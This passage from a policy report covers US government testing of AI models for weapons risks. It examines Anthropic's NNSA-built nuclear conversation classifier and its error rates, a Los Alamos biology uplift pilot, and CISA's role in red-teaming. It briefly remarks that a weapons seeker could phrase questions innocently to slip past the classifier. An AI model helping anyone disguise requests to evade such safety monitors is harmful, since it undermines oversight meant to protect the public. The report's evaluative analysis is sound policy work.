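2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
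4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

NNSA could therefore tell Anthropic what a worrying conversation looks like without explaining the weapons physics behind it. But the list presumably leaves out any warning sign that would itself reveal a secret.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since its only errors were missed concerning prompts, these figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning. On a real service, harmless questions about nuclear topics vastly outnumber attempts to build a bomb, so the overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the classifier performs there.

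The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence that they would be rare in practice. Anthropic used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the final test had about 300, only about 80 were harmless, and no false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 or 4%. Even at a rate of 1%, if 100 out of 100,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them, and reviewers would have to pick those out from about 1,000 false alarms.

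The classifier produced false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic responds that the classifier is one of several tools. Another tool summarises groups of flagged conversations, and with that extra context, that tool correctly identified the conversations as harmless.

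Anthropic also reports that the classifier caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but they were using deliberately concerning prompts, and a careful weapons engineer would try to make their questions look like a student's. The company says the classifier performed well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them. Missed threats would be especially hard to count because nobody knows how many threats those conversations contained.

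Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raises the more basic objection that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise as security theater. The objection is strongest for closely held design details and weaker for help with combining public information or finding errors in a calculation, which a model could give without having seen any secret. NNSA's red-teaming presumably produced evidence on this question, but the results are secret, so neither Khlaaf nor readers of Anthropic's announcement can use them.

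The partnership's future became uncertain early in 2026. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is unclear how that review ended, or whether the department counted testing a model for dangers as using it. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but would need the agency's help to update the warning signs as NNSA learns more.

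### Los Alamos and biological uplift

The most detailed published test from one of the ten laboratories concerns biology. Los Alamos and OpenAI announced their study in July 2024, also before the taskforce began. According to Los Alamos, they initially planned to test how much ChatGPT-4o helped experts carry out and troubleshoot safe laboratory tasks. The pilot that the researchers eventually published used beginners and a different model.

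Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, explain why beginners matter. Control of nuclear material limits who can build a nuclear weapon, but people can grow biological agents with common equipment. One of the main barriers for an amateur is the need for practical skill, which written tests do not measure.

The researchers recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant had to insert a gene into harmless *E. coli* bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

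| Result | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The apparently large effect in the first row is a difference of two people. If the model had made no difference, its group would still have had at least three of the four first-attempt successes about a quarter of the time by chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers call the results "consistent with" uplift and acknowledge that the study was too small for statistical significance. Los Alamos National Laboratory's earlier summary, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), more confidently presented the findings as showing ways that AI can raise a novice's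 skills.

The observations are probably more useful than the scores. In early trials with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model told volunteers to press red buttons on machines that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce misuse by having models refuse to give specific instructions for operating laboratory equipment. Such refusals would also hinder students.

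Studies like this take weeks or months, which is too long to repeat them for every new model and may exceed the 30 days that NSM-25 allowed for a nuclear evaluation. The researchers propose running a few large experiments to find where models help people most, then turning the findings into quick benchmarks. Los Alamos paid for the pilot from its own research fund, and OpenAI provided access to the models. The paper does not mention the taskforce, so this too was a separate arrangement. It does propose a consortium to run larger studies, which would suit the taskforce because it includes ten laboratories.

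### Using AI and testing it

The laboratories have also assessed how useful models are to science. In 2025, hundreds of scientists tried the latest models on their own research problems in sessions held on a single day, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. At least eight of the taskforce's ten laboratories took part. The purpose was to learn what the models could do for research, though finding that a model can do a difficult physics calculation is also relevant to security.

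This interest in using AI predates Trump. Biden's Energy Department planned to build the world's most powerful AI systems for science, energy and national security. In 2026 the department's most prominent AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up scientific discovery. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) on the programme credits it with securing billions of dollars in public-private partnerships.

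A cloud computing environment that NNSA (2026) announced on 30 June could serve both purposes. It was set up with Amazon Web Services for information up to the level of Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes nuclear weapons secrets. NNSA presented it as part of its digital modernization, but testers could in principle use such a system to run a commercial model alongside the weapons data they need to judge its answers, much as NSM-25 had envisaged.

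## Homeland Security, CISA and the National Institutes of Health

Biden ordered the NSA and the Energy Department to build tests of their own. He gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) a supporting role and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) none, although both have knowledge that testers need. DHS knows how attackers get into power companies and hospitals, and NIH has scientists who can judge whether a laboratory procedure would work. Since the taskforce began, CISA, the DHS agency for cybersecurity, has gained a role in designing the government's classified cyber test. It has also lost about a third of its staff over that time. The only public record of NIH's part in the taskforce is its name on the list of founding members.

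### What CISA knows about attacks

CISA helps defend civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, such as the power grid and water utilities. It scans organisations' systems for flaws, checks their settings and sends specialists to try to break in. It also warns about flaws that attackers could exploit.

This experience could make model tests more realistic. For example, the simulated company network in the institute's test of Kimi K3 had no active defenders. People who have broken into real utilities, with permission, could advise on which defences and old equipment a better simulation should include. CISA's contacts are also useful after a test. If the NSA found that a new model could exploit a flaw in pumping equipment, CISA could warn the water companies.

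CISA has also tested AI directly. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required it to run a pilot on how well AI tools find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* (2024). Lisa Einstein, who led the pilot, became the agency's first chief AI officer in the summer of 2024. The pilot tested tools for defenders, but attackers look for the same flaws, so some of its methods would probably suit the taskforce's tests.

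### Red-teaming as software testing

Two CISA officials, Spring and Bawa, argue in *AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming is one part of the testing of AI systems, which is itself one part of ordinary software testing. Engineers have tested software for safety and security for more than four decades, and they write that AI evaluators should "avoid reinventing the wheel". Baksh's *CISA urges use of traditional software evaluation framework for ‘red-teaming’ AI* (2024) dates the post to 26 November 2024, six days after NIST announced the taskforce.

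Spring and Bawa answer three reasons people give for treating AI as a special case. The first is that AI can hurt people. Other software can too, and in 1986 flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The second is that AI must handle situations its designers did not foresee, but so must the software in a car's brakes. The third is that AI behaves unpredictably, so a small change in the input can completely change the output. Spring and Bawa point to a flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control of the whole machine by changing a few bytes of input.

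The comparison works well for an AI system with a definite job. If a water company buys a model to monitor its pumps, testers can check whether it does that job and whether an intruder can manipulate it. The comparison works less well for the taskforce's main question, which is how much a general-purpose model would help an attacker. The Therac-25 failed because it did something its makers never intended, but a model that writes a working attack program on request has not malfunctioned. Ordinary software testing has few methods for measuring that kind of help. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires some adaptation, but think the differences are too small to justify a drastically different approach.

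CISA was to help the taskforce build evaluation methods and benchmarks that fit into existing security testing, and to provide expertise on cybersecurity testing. NIST described CISA's role less specifically. The vulnerability management staff in CISA's Cybersecurity Division would do much of the work. These plans date from the taskforce's first week, and it is unclear how much of the work CISA went on to do.

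Outside the taskforce, CISA had already begun receiving requests to try to break into language models that organisations were using. CISA also publishes a playbook on how AI companies and their customers can voluntarily share security information with it. The White House ordered the creation of a centre for sharing such information in 2025, but in February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, could describe only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

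### The roadmap for biological and chemical tests

DHS also works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, separately from CISA. In 2024, before the taskforce existed, the DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction reported to President Biden on how AI might help people make such weapons. The office warned that AI could lower the barriers for would-be attackers.

NSM-25 built on this expertise. For classified biological and chemical tests, unlike cyber and nuclear ones, Biden first wanted a plan. The Energy Department, DHS and AISI had 210 days, until 22 May 2025, to write a roadmap, in consultation with the Defense Department and other agencies. According to the White House text, it had to consider:

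- the scope, scale and priority of the classified evaluations;
- safeguards to ensure that nobody would mistake evaluations and simulations for the development of offensive weapons;
- safeguards for testing that involves sensitive or classified information;
- ways to keep the evaluations going over time.

The second item reflects a problem that is much less serious in cybersecurity. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States has joined, bans the development of biological weapons. If a model proposes a way to make a pathogen more dangerous, the surest way to find out whether it works is to try it, but a secret government laboratory doing so would look much like a weapons programme. Even a simulation could alarm other countries if they learned of it without knowing its purpose. Testers can reduce the problem by using harmless organisms, as Los Alamos did, or by having experts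 judge the model's answers on paper, but both methods give less certain evidence about real weapons.

Beyond the roadmap, DHS had the continuing job of helping to assess whether proposed tests were feasible, interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks. DHS is well suited to interpreting results because it has information about threats. For example, a model's ability to help with a particular toxin is more worrying if DHS knows of a group trying to make it.

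The roadmap was to go to the national security adviser, and Biden did not require anyone to publish it. It is unclear whether the agencies finished it. By the deadline, Trump had been president for four months, and the Energy Department's pilot project for running the tests was due 60 days later. Trump's rescission of NSM-25 in June 2026 ended the task if it was still open.

### The National Institutes of Health

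NIH, which conducts and funds biomedical research, has many scientists who could review biology questions as experts reviewed the chemistry questions in DualChem. Expert review is the part of biological testing that is hardest to automate. A model can write a fluent laboratory procedure with one wrong step, and a biologist who has done similar work will often notice the error, while a general reader will not and an automatic grader may not.

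NIH also has experience with research that could make pathogens more dangerous, and it applies the government's special rules for such work to the projects it funds. People who review these projects know which findings are already in the open literature and which would be new to most specialists. That knowledge matters for measuring uplift, because a model that repeats a textbook adds little to what a determined person could look up. NIH would probably be more useful for the institute's unclassified tests than for the Energy Department's classified ones, since most NIH scientists do open research.

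None of this shows that NIH has tested a model for the taskforce. NIST lists NIH as a founding member but does not describe its task. NIST also has not named the current members, so it is unclear whether NIH is still one.

NSM-25's biological provisions mention Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, but not NIH. The department was one of several that had 240 days, until 21 June 2025, to support the use of AI and powerful computers for biosecurity. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists the tools Biden had in mind, including algorithms for screening orders of synthetic genetic material and screening of orders to "cloud labs", which run experiments remotely for customers. Such tools could stop a dangerous order whether or not a chatbot helped to write it, but they do not measure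 what the chatbot can do.

### CISA's duties under the 2026 order

Executive Order 14409 gave CISA more duties, most of them led by others. The table is based on the White House text of 2 June 2026.

| Task | CISA's part | Who leads or decides |
|---|---|---|
| Directives and guidance on defending civilian federal systems, within 30 days | Issues them on behalf of DHS | CISA, after consulting the White House |
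| Clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Consulted | Treasury |
| Grants for AI tools that detect flaws | Helps identify available money | White House budget office |
| Classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities | Helps design it | Treasury, the NSA and CISA together |
| Decision that a model is a covered frontier model | Consulted | NSA director |

The directives also had to make it easier for agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to get security tools. These tools could include covered frontier models where appropriate. The NSA's decisions therefore affect which models CISA may need to help a small hospital obtain and use safely.

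The clearinghouse moves responsibility away from CISA. CISA previously had the central role in identifying and warning about exploitable flaws, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Andersen, by then acting director, was nevertheless optimistic after Trump signed the order. "You can just Control-F and search our name", he told a conference, promising that binding directives would follow soon. Cybersecurity Dive, which reported his remarks, noted that more than a thousand people had left the agency, including key experts in AI security.

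CISA also did not get access to Anthropic's Mythos when other agencies did, Axios reported in May. It received full access to the preview version about a week after Trump signed the order, but still lacked clear guidance from the White House, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). CISA then had roughly seven weeks before the benchmark was due. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned whether CISA could do its share of the work, calling the agency "in tatters". How much CISA contributed is unknown because the benchmark is classified.

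CISA's consulting role has become more important since then because of a change at another office that the NSA director must consult. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Sean Cairncross left as National Cyber Director in November and that Jay Clayton took over as acting director while remaining director of national intelligence. Clayton also oversees the NSA, so until the Senate confirms a replacement, CISA is the only civilian cyber agency among those consulted whose head does not. CISA's own head is temporary, and Michael LoSapio, the Palantir security executive whom Trump nominated to lead the agency, faces opposition from senators of both parties.

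### Staff and money

CISA's losses began with buyouts and layoffs in early 2025. That year the administration asked Congress to cut $495 million from CISA's budget, and Congress reduced the cut to about $300 million, according to McKay's *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (2026). Estimates of the next cut vary, probably because they start from different baselines. McKay cites a Congressional Research Service figure of about $2.49 billion for fiscal year 2027, $386 million less than in 2025. Axios reports a cut of up to $707 million and 766 posts. Congress had not passed the proposal by mid-November.

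The proposal would make large cuts to the Cybersecurity Division, which was supposed to do much of CISA's work for the taskforce. CISA has already reduced its help to infrastructure operators. In late August it dropped six types of free security assessment that its regional staff had offered them, saying the services were redundant.

The agency is also hiring. According to Sabin, about 400 candidates were in hiring or security clearance in November, and Andersen planned at least 600 more hires. Together they would roughly match the number who left, although new recruits will take time to replace experienced specialists. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told McKay that the hiring was "not durable" while the White House was proposing deeper cuts. Montgomery (2026) described greater damage than is clear from the staffing figures, telling a House subcommittee in April that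 CISA was operating at less than half its capacity. He also blamed Congress, where unrelated disputes had blocked important legislation.

### Missing from the Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate the government's engagement with infrastructure operators, among others, which is close to what CISA already does. But CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the force, and experts told Geller that the force could struggle to work with operators without the agency (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

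Small operators are the main concern. James Lewis, a former US cyber diplomat, told McKay about local water utilities with around 12 employees, where "one guy does cybersecurity in his spare time". A large bank can talk to the White House and the AI companies by itself, but a utility that small needs someone to call with a warning and help it install the fix. Larger companies have difficulties too. An industry source told Axios in May that the cuts had made it harder to know whom to tell about threats.

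At a meeting on November 12, the task force discussed how to get operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire the following month. Earlier that year, CISA had set up ANCHOR-CI, its own framework for coordinating with operators, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*. The task force could use ANCHOR-CI instead of building new relationships.

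The administration has not clearly explained CISA's absence in public. White House spokesperson Liz Huston told Sabin, who had asked more generally about turnover in cyber leadership, that the administration was taking a "whole-of-government approach". The same phrase appears in the title of the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published that week. CISA may be helping the force without publicity, and it keeps its duties under the June order either way. Axios noted that some experts also doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before the cuts, so including it would not guarantee success.

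The task force has asked outside advisers about risks that fall within the fields of both DHS and NIH. In mid-October it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The task force has 120 days to finish its own work, so the council has little time to commission new tests and will probably have to rely on what agencies and companies already know.
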